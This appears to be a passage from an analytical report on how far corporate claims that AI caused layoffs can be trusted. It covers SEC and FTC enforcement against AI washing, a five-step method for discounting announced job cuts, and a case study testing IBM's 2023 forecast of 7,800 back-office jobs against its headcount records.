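The SEC is bringing fewer cases and concentrating on fraud. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) counts 122 enforcement actions in the first half of 2026, down from 146 a year earlier. The 456 actions in the fiscal year to September 2025 were reportedly the fewest in about 20 years. David Woodcock, who became enforcement director in May, describes his approach as "back to basics", with accounting, disclosure and the protection of small investors among his top priorities. Gibson Dunn expects the pace to increase because filings rose in June and the SEC is hiring.

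Fleischaker (2026) notes in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* that the SEC's unit for cyber and emerging technologies still treats misstatements about AI as a priority. SEC examiners also planned to check in 2026 whether the financial firms they supervise describe their AI accurately, according to AltsWire's *SEC Division of Examinations Unveils 2026 Priorities*.

Large companies that merely exaggerate probably face less risk than before. Mondaq's *SEC Enforcement in Financial Reporting and Disclosure Fiscal 2025 Year End Update* reports that financial sanctions against companies fell to their lowest level since 2012, and that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has long argued that such penalties hurt shareholders and do little to deter. He prefers to pursue individuals. In March the acting enforcement director said the SEC wasn't looking for companies that make an honest mistake, fix it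 and help the investors they harmed.

Settlements may become less informative too. In May 2026 the SEC dropped a 1972 policy that barred settling defendants from publicly denying its allegations. A company can now settle an SEC case over its AI claims and keep telling customers that the claims were true.

### Investor lawsuits and the Federal Trade Commission

Investors filed seven class actions related to AI in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025, according to Cornerstone Research figures cited by Quinn Emanuel. Fleischaker notes several more in 2026. Lawyers evidently think AI claims are worth suing over, but a filing is weak evidence that a company lied, because investors often sue when a share price falls, whatever the reason.

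A dismissal is also weak evidence that the company told the truth. iLearningEngines sold what it called AI-driven education and training software. Miller & Chevalier (2026), the law firm representing its former chief executive, Harish Chidambaran, announced on 27 March 2026 that a court had permanently dismissed an investor class action over the company's revenue. The court found that the investors had not adequately alleged false statements, scienter (intent to deceive or recklessness), a loss caused by the alleged fraud, or their right to sue.

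Three weeks later, federal prosecutors unsealed a ten-count indictment of Chidambaran and the former finance chief (Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives*, 2026). CFO Dive (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse the two of inventing "virtually all" of the company's customer relationships and revenue. Neither the dismissal nor the indictment establishes whether the revenue was real. The investors had to make their case before getting the kind of evidence that prosecutors can gather by subpoenaing bank records and questioning customers.

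The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive marketing, doesn't have to prove intent or harm to investors. Global Investigations Review's *US enforcement agencies intensify scrutiny of AI washing* (2025) lists cases including those against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", and Evolv, which makes security scanners. The FTC began more than a dozen AI-washing cases in 2025, and many of the latest involve claims made to other businesses, according to Fleischaker.

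The FTC could therefore become involved when companies that sell AI attribute layoffs to it. If Salesforce or Block tells business customers that its tools let it operate with thousands fewer people, its explanation for the job cuts is also an advertisement. Fleischaker adds that the advertising industry's own watchdog has objected to productivity claims based on users' impressions instead of measurements, although its decisions are not legally binding.

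### How a case over a layoff explanation could be built

Existing law would be enough to punish a company that lied to investors about why it cut jobs. It would matter little whether the chief executive was speaking to staff or on a podcast, as long as the statement was public and investors could be expected to act on it. Investigators would look for board papers showing that the company set the number of cuts before anyone had assessed the AI, or logs showing that the system handled few cases. They might also find a contract that sent the same work abroad, or layoff notices that don't match the public explanation.

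Former employees could be valuable witnesses because, as Bracewell's David Shargel points out, staff tend to know how far their employer uses AI. The SEC pays rewards to whistleblowers, and by August it had ordered 18 awards in 2026 worth at least $80 million, according to Gibson Dunn. In May it fined a footwear retailer $148,000 for making departing employees give up their right to such rewards. A company that carries out mass layoffs therefore risks a penalty if it uses severance agreements to discourage whistleblowing.

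Materiality would depend heavily on the reason the company had hidden. Suppose a company with $1 billion of revenue and a 60% gross margin cuts staff who cost $120 million a year, and says that AI now does their work. Investors would expect profit to rise by about $120 million. If the real reason for the cuts was an expected 15% fall in revenue, the company would also expect to lose $90 million of gross profit, so profit would rise by only $30 million, which investors would clearly want to know. If the company had simply hired too many people, revenue would not fall and profit would rise by the full $120 million. The AI explanation would still be false, but it would be much harder to argue that it was material.

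Defendants could also cite the finding by Ma's team that share prices have barely moved, on average, after layoffs attributed to AI. That would not settle an individual case, because a false explanation can stop a share price from falling without making it rise.

Proving the real reason for job cuts would be harder still. In *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991), a merger case, the Supreme Court held that directors' stated reasons for a decision can count as statements of fact. But it also held that hiding a motive is not enough for liability unless the statement misleads shareholders about its subject. By that reasoning, a bank with excellent AI tools that cited them to explain cuts it was making after a bad quarter might avoid liability, because what it said about the tools was true. It would be at greater risk of liability if the tools did not work.

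The claims in well-known announcements would be difficult to challenge for similar reasons. Dorsey's statement that a smaller team "can do more" is partly an opinion and partly a forecast, so it could be honest even if Block had been overstaffed. A plaintiff would have a stronger case against Salesforce, because Benioff said he needed fewer people and a spokesperson later said AI had not replaced the roles, but the contradiction doesn't prove that either of them lied. The saving may also have been too small to matter to investors, since it was only about 1% of Salesforce's revenue if the 4,000 support staff cost $100,000 each. A plaintiff would do better to argue that the claim mattered because it promoted Agentforce, the product Salesforce wanted investors to value.

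The SEC might not have to prove intent if it charged negligence. It would need to tie the explanation to money the company obtained by offering or selling securities, and most companies don't sell new shares to the public while they are cutting jobs. But in the Presto case, the SEC counted shares registered for employees' stock options among the relevant offerings. Many technology companies have such plans, so the SEC may be able to charge negligence even when a company isn't selling new shares to the public.

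### Why there are no such cases yet

The lack of penalties is very weak evidence that companies have told the truth about their layoffs. Employers began citing AI in large numbers only in 2025, and fraud cases often take two years or more to produce results, according to an SEC statement reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Suppose 50 companies gave false explanations over the past year, the SEC will eventually charge one in 20 of them, and it files a tenth of such cases within a year. The chance of seeing no case by now would still be 78% (0.995^50).

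Outsiders usually can't tell whether the SEC has looked into an explanation and found nothing wrong or has never looked into it. The SEC closed 1,095 matters without action in fiscal 2025, according to Gibson Dunn, but that total doesn't show what the matters were about.

Presto's example may lead companies to check their automation rates with lawyers before publishing them, but there is no comparable case over attributing layoffs to AI, so executives have had no penalty to learn from. For now, the law against lying to investors adds little reason to believe an explanation given in a press release or interview.

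That could change quickly if the SEC brought one case against a large employer. Patterson Belknap's *SEC Enforcement Results for FY 2025* notes that the SEC has at least five years to bring most actions, and that its priorities may change with its leadership. The SEC could therefore still bring charges in 2031 over explanations companies gave in 2026, and by then it will be much clearer whether AI took over the work.

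## How forecasters and policymakers can discount an announcement

Regulators may take years to establish whether a company told the truth about its job cuts, but forecasters and policymakers have to interpret an announcement when it appears. They can discount the announced figure, reducing it to estimate AI's true effect. The right discount varies by company. Qantas is moving most of the work to India, so its figure needs a much larger discount than that of a company whose case logs show an AI system doing the work.

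### A procedure in five steps

1. Identify the type of claim. A company may say that AI does the work now, that it will do the work later, or that it does as much work as a given number of people. Forecasters should write down the company's own words, because press reports often turn a forecast into a layoff.
2. Find the baseline. This is the number of people who did the work before the AI system arrived, including contractors, and the number the company had planned to employ without it.
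3. List the rival causes, such as earlier over-hiring, falling sales, offshoring, the sale of a division and the cost of data centres.
4. Choose a date and a record that will test the claim. Doing this before estimating makes it harder to move the test later.
5. Estimate how many of the announced cuts AI will really have caused by that date, as a range as well as a single number.

Employers can apply much the same test to themselves. Elena Magrini, an economist at Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that employers should define the problem and the outcome they want, then measure whether AI does better than the status quo. Error rates and response times are good measures for this, unlike counts of how often staff use a tool, which staff can inflate, as Amazon employees did with an internal AI leaderboard.

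### From 4,000 announced cuts to 1,152

Suppose a company announces 4,000 job cuts and credits AI. All the percentages below are illustrative:

- The company carries out 90% of the cuts, or 3,600.
- Half of those, 1,800, would not have happened without AI.
- The company doesn't move 80% of those jobs to contractors or abroad, which leaves 1,440.
- Of those cuts, 80% last at least a year, which leaves 1,152.

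The estimate is 29% of the announced figure, a 71% discount. The next table varies one input at a time.

| Input | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts carried out | 70% | 896 | 100% | 1,280 |
| Would not have happened without AI | 20% | 461 | 80% | 1,843 |
| Not moved to contractors or abroad | 50% | 720 | 95% | 1,368 |
| Last at least a year | 60% | 864 | 95% | 1,368 |

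The most important input is the share that would not have happened without AI, because outsiders know least about it. A forecaster with one day for the case should look for evidence of what the company would have done without AI, such as an old hiring plan or an earlier savings target. The result ranges from 168 with every input at its low value to 2,888 with every input at its high value.

The inputs also tend to move together. If the AI system works well, it probably caused more of the cuts, and the company has less reason to send the work abroad or rehire. Suppose the system is equally likely to work well or badly. The last three inputs are 80%, 95% and 95% if it works well, and 20%, 65% and 65% if it works badly. They still average 50%, 80% and 80%, but the result is about 2,600 in the first case and 300 in the second, which averages about 1,450 rather than 1,152. A forecaster can avoid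 this error by calculating the two cases separately, which also shows that the single estimate is far from both results.

The 1,152 jobs lost because of AI would include any that a company cut to pay for data centres, even if AI does not now do that work. If AI does the work in three-quarters of the 1,152 cases, it has replaced workers in 864 jobs.

### How far an announcement should change a reader's mind

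Forecasters can also ask how likely it is that AI has replaced any workers at the company at all. Suppose that it has at 20 companies out of 100. If 60% of those 20 would announce it, and 40% of the other 80 would make the same announcement for other reasons, the probability for a company that announces is

(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.12 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 27%

The announcement raises the probability that AI has really replaced workers only from 20% to 27%, because companies where it hasn't are almost as likely to make the same announcement. Ten news articles about the same announcement don't raise the probability further.

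A detailed statement should carry more weight, because a company with nothing to report would find it harder to make. Suppose a company publishes how many cases its system completed, how many it handed back to people, and how many people now do the work, including contractors. If 30% of companies with real substitution would publish this and only 5% of the others would, the probability that the substitution is real rises from 20% to 60%. The 5% allows for cases like Presto's, whose automation rate was detailed but misleading.

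A company's statements also deserve more weight on points where lying would be expensive, but not on others. Salesforce's purchase of Fin, for example, supports its stated belief in AI support agents but not its claim about 4,000 jobs. Similarly, an audit would make a claim about AI more believable only if the auditor examined the system's case records as well as the wage bill.

### IBM's forecast of 7,800 back-office jobs

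IBM made one of the first large forecasts of this kind, and there are now more than three years of later statements to compare it with. In May 2023 its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said IBM would suspend or slow hiring in back-office functions such as human resources. These functions employed about 26,000 people. Ford (2023), in *IBM's CEO expects A.I. to be so good at back office work*, quotes him as saying he "could easily see" AI and automation replacing 30% of them, or about 7,800 jobs, over five years. Krishna gave employment verification letters as an example of work that could be automated, and said other tasks, such as evaluating the make-up of the workforce, would probably stay with people for a decade.

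This was a forecast, and it didn't require any layoffs. Confino (2023), in *IBM CEO who plans hiring pause for 7,800 jobs due to A.I*, reports that Krishna later said the press had "slightly misquoted" him. IBM would simply not refill the back-office jobs that people left, at a normal rate of 5% to 6% a year, for five years. At 6%, the arithmetic gives exactly the announced figure:

26,000 × 6% × 5 = 7,800

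The match may be a coincidence. But if Krishna reached the number this way, it measures how many people usually leave, not how much of their work AI can do. It would also be slightly too high, because fewer people remain each year, so 5% to 6% attrition would remove about 5,900 to 6,900 jobs in five years.

The choice of baseline can reverse the result. Ford put IBM's total workforce at about 260,000, while IBM's annual report listed 288,300 employees at the end of 2022. IBM had 264,300 at the end of 2025, which is about 4,000 more than Ford's figure but 24,000 fewer than IBM's own. IBM's figures are the better choice because the company counted employees the same way each year. The figures for 2023 to 2025 come from IBM's *Data and Policies* web page.

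| End of year | Employees | Temporary and part-time staff (full-time equivalent) | Events that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 288,300 | 14,800 | IBM sold its healthcare software business |
| 2023 | 282,200 | 14,400 | IBM announced about 3,900 cuts in January; Krishna made his forecast in May |
| 2024 | 270,300 | 14,200 | IBM sold The Weather Company's assets |
| 2025 | 264,300 | 13,800 | IBM bought the software company HashiCorp; it announced thousands of layoffs in November |

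IBM's total headcount fell by about three times the number forecast, but that doesn't show the forecast came true, because IBM had other reasons to shrink. According to Ford (2023), the January 2023 cuts mainly affected staff left over after IBM spun off its infrastructure business, Kyndryl, and its Watson Health unit. To test the forecast, we would need to know how many of the 26,000 back-office jobs remain, which the table doesn't show.

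IBM's statements about AI replacing people involve much smaller numbers than Krishna's forecast. In April 2023 he wrote that fewer than 50 people now did human resources work that had once taken 700. In October he said back-office roles had fallen by "like 800" over three to four years, while engineering and sales roles had risen by "like 8,000", and Confino (2023) adds that IBM had let nobody go in the process. In May 2025 he told the Wall Street Journal that AI had replaced the work of "a couple hundred" human resources staff, as quoted in Slashdot's *IBM CEO Says AI Has Replaced Hundreds of Workers*. SHRM notes that IBM did not specify when those reductions happened, so the three figures may overlap. Even if they don't, they total about 1,650, a fifth of the forecast, and most of those reductions came before Krishna made the forecast.

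Krishna also said in May 2025 that "our total employment has actually gone up" (Shibu, 2025, *IBM Replaced Hundreds of HR Workers With AI, According to Its CEO*). As it stands, his statement conflicts with IBM's own records, which show that its year-end headcount fell by 18,000 in the two years before and by another 6,000 in 2025. He may have been comparing with an earlier date, or thinking of the jobs IBM added in engineering and sales.

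IBM's savings aren't conclusive either. In its 2025 annual report, IBM claims about $4.5 billion in productivity savings since the start of 2023, and Knight (2026) reports in *Workforce economics reshapes AI strategy* that the finance chief expects $5.5 billion in 2026. But IBM was already expecting $2 billion a year from efficiency measures before Krishna made his forecast, so the total doesn't measure AI's effect. IBM also sells AI tools and uses its own experience with them to win customers.

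In February 2026 IBM said it would triple entry-level hiring in the US that year. Its head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, said AI could do most of the entry-level jobs of two to three years earlier, so IBM had to rewrite them (Axios, *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI*, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), junior engineers would do less routine coding and spend more time with customers, and human resources staff would step in where chatbots fell short. IBM declined to give hiring figures (Constantz, *IBM to triple entry-level US hiring with roles recast for AI era*). If IBM had been hiring 1,000 entry-level workers a year, tripling that would add 2,000 people, less than half the number its workforce fell by in 2025, so the company could keep its promise and still shrink.

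If LaMoreaux is correct, AI can now do much of the routine work Krishna had in mind, but he may still have been wrong about the jobs, because IBM has chosen to give at least some of the workers other tasks.

The five years end in May 2028. At a steady pace, about 5,600 of the 7,800 jobs should have gone by December 2026, and IBM has publicly credited AI with a fraction of that. A forecaster could estimate the final number from attrition. If 5.5% of back-office staff leave each year and IBM refills half of those jobs, since it spoke of slowing hiring as well as suspending it, about 3,400 jobs would go by 2028. If half of those losses would not have happened without AI, and IBM moves a fifth of that work elsewhere, AI would have replaced about 1,350 jobs, 17% of the forecast. That figure would fall to about 540 if AI accounted for only 20% of the losses. It would rise to about 5,300 if 6% of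 staff left each year, IBM refilled no jobs, AI accounted for 80% of the losses and IBM moved only 5% of the work. IBM could narrow this range a great deal by publishing its current count of back-office staff and contractors.

Some later accounts of the forecast are wrong. People Matters' *IBM fires 8,000 for AI efficiency* describes it as about 8,000 layoffs in 2023, mostly in human resources. A forecaster who found this article first would start from mass layoffs that Krishna never announced.

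### Reasons to discount less

Applying a large discount to every announcement would also produce errors, because companies make many AI-related reductions without announcing them. In the four-country survey, UK firms that expected AI to shrink their workforce said about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people. If the same were true of the company that announced 4,000 cuts, and all of those cuts were dismissals, the 1,152 attributed to AI would be a third of AI's total effect there, which would be about 3,500 jobs (3 × 1,152). That total is close to the announced 4,000, but most of it would come from reduced hiring, which the announcement didn't count.

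Other companies hide AI's role. In the example with 100 companies, 8 of the 20 where AI has replaced workers say nothing, and so do 48 of the other 80. The probability that AI has replaced workers at a silent company is therefore 14%. Similarly, employers' blank answers on New York's layoff notices don't rule out AI as a cause.

Earlier failures also become a worse guide as AI improves. In October 2023 Krishna thought AI could do 10% to 20% of "lower level tasks", and less than two and a half years later his head of human resources said it could do most of the old entry-level jobs. Their company sells AI, but other evidence also points to rapid improvement. For example, the success rate of OpenAI's agents on tasks of two to four hours doubled in seven months. The failure of Commonwealth Bank's 2025 voice bot is therefore weak evidence about how a bot introduced by a bank in 2027 will perform.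 A cut that came too early can also become realised substitution later, once the tools can do the work, so forecasters should repeat the estimate at least once a year.

Comparing forecasts with later records can help forecasters notice when their discount is too large. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to account for an average of 29% of the cuts in ten announcements, and later records show an average of 45%. The forecaster should then discount the next announcement less, after allowing for companies being more willing to publish good results.

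### What policymakers can do with an announcement

Announcements are most useful to policymakers as an early warning. A company may name the occupation, the town and the software months before anything appears in official statistics. A labour department can then ask for the system's case records, the number of contractors and the size of the team. It should ask for the baseline first, because that is much harder to reconstruct once people have left. It should also inspect some companies that have announced nothing, because if it visits only those that mention AI, others will learn not to mention it.

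Confidential surveys and payroll data are much better sources for a national total of jobs lost to AI than a sum of corporate announcements. Employers attributed 142,393 US job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026. Applying the 71% discount to that count would give about 41,000, but this figure would mean very little because the discount came from invented inputs for one company and the count covers announcements, not jobs lost. The finance chiefs surveyed by Duke University and two Federal Reserve banks expected AI to eliminate about 12 times as many jobs in 2026 as the 41,000 figure.

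Even weak evidence can be enough to justify action if being late is expensive. Suppose a state can pay $5 million for retraining that will be wasted if AI isn't replacing workers at a company. If AI is replacing them, the retraining will prevent longer unemployment that would cost $20 million. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of real substitution is above

5 ÷ 20 = 25%

The state should wait if the probability is 20% and act if it is 27%, so the small change from a single announcement would reverse the decision. The state could also spend $50,000 on an inspection before committing $5 million. The inspection would be worthwhile at either probability if it were reasonably likely to find the answer.

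If the state acts too early, it wastes money and may also train people for work that AI takes over next or discourage a company from adopting a useful tool. If it acts too late, workers may use up their savings or take worse jobs, and no later programme fully repairs the damage. Policymakers should therefore quickly take steps they can easily reverse, such as collecting data or offering optional training, but require much stronger evidence before they restrict the use of AI or redesign a school system.

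### Proposals for better data

Economists have been asking for better records since well before the current layoffs. In the 2017 Nature article *Track how technology is transforming work*, Tom Mitchell and Erik Brynjolfsson argued that governments should combine their own statistics with data that private companies already hold. The ADP payroll study shows how useful such data can be, although one payroll company's clients don't represent every employer.

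Morgan Frank and colleagues (2019), in *Toward understanding the impact of artificial intelligence on labor*, called for more detailed data on workplace skills and for data that follow changes over time and between places. For example, if IBM's human resources staff now handle only what a chatbot can't, their job titles may be the same as in 2022, and a count of occupations would not show the change in their work.

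Statistical agencies can also ask employers directly whether AI has taken over workers' tasks and changed the number of employees, as the US Census Bureau did in a supplement to its Business Trends and Outlook Survey from December 2023 to February 2024. Asking the same firms every year and linking their answers to payroll tax records would let researchers compare employers that adopted AI with similar ones that did not. The bureau could keep the companies' names confidential, as the central banks' surveys do. Confidential answers would not help anyone check a particular chief executive's claim, so policymakers would still need inspections.
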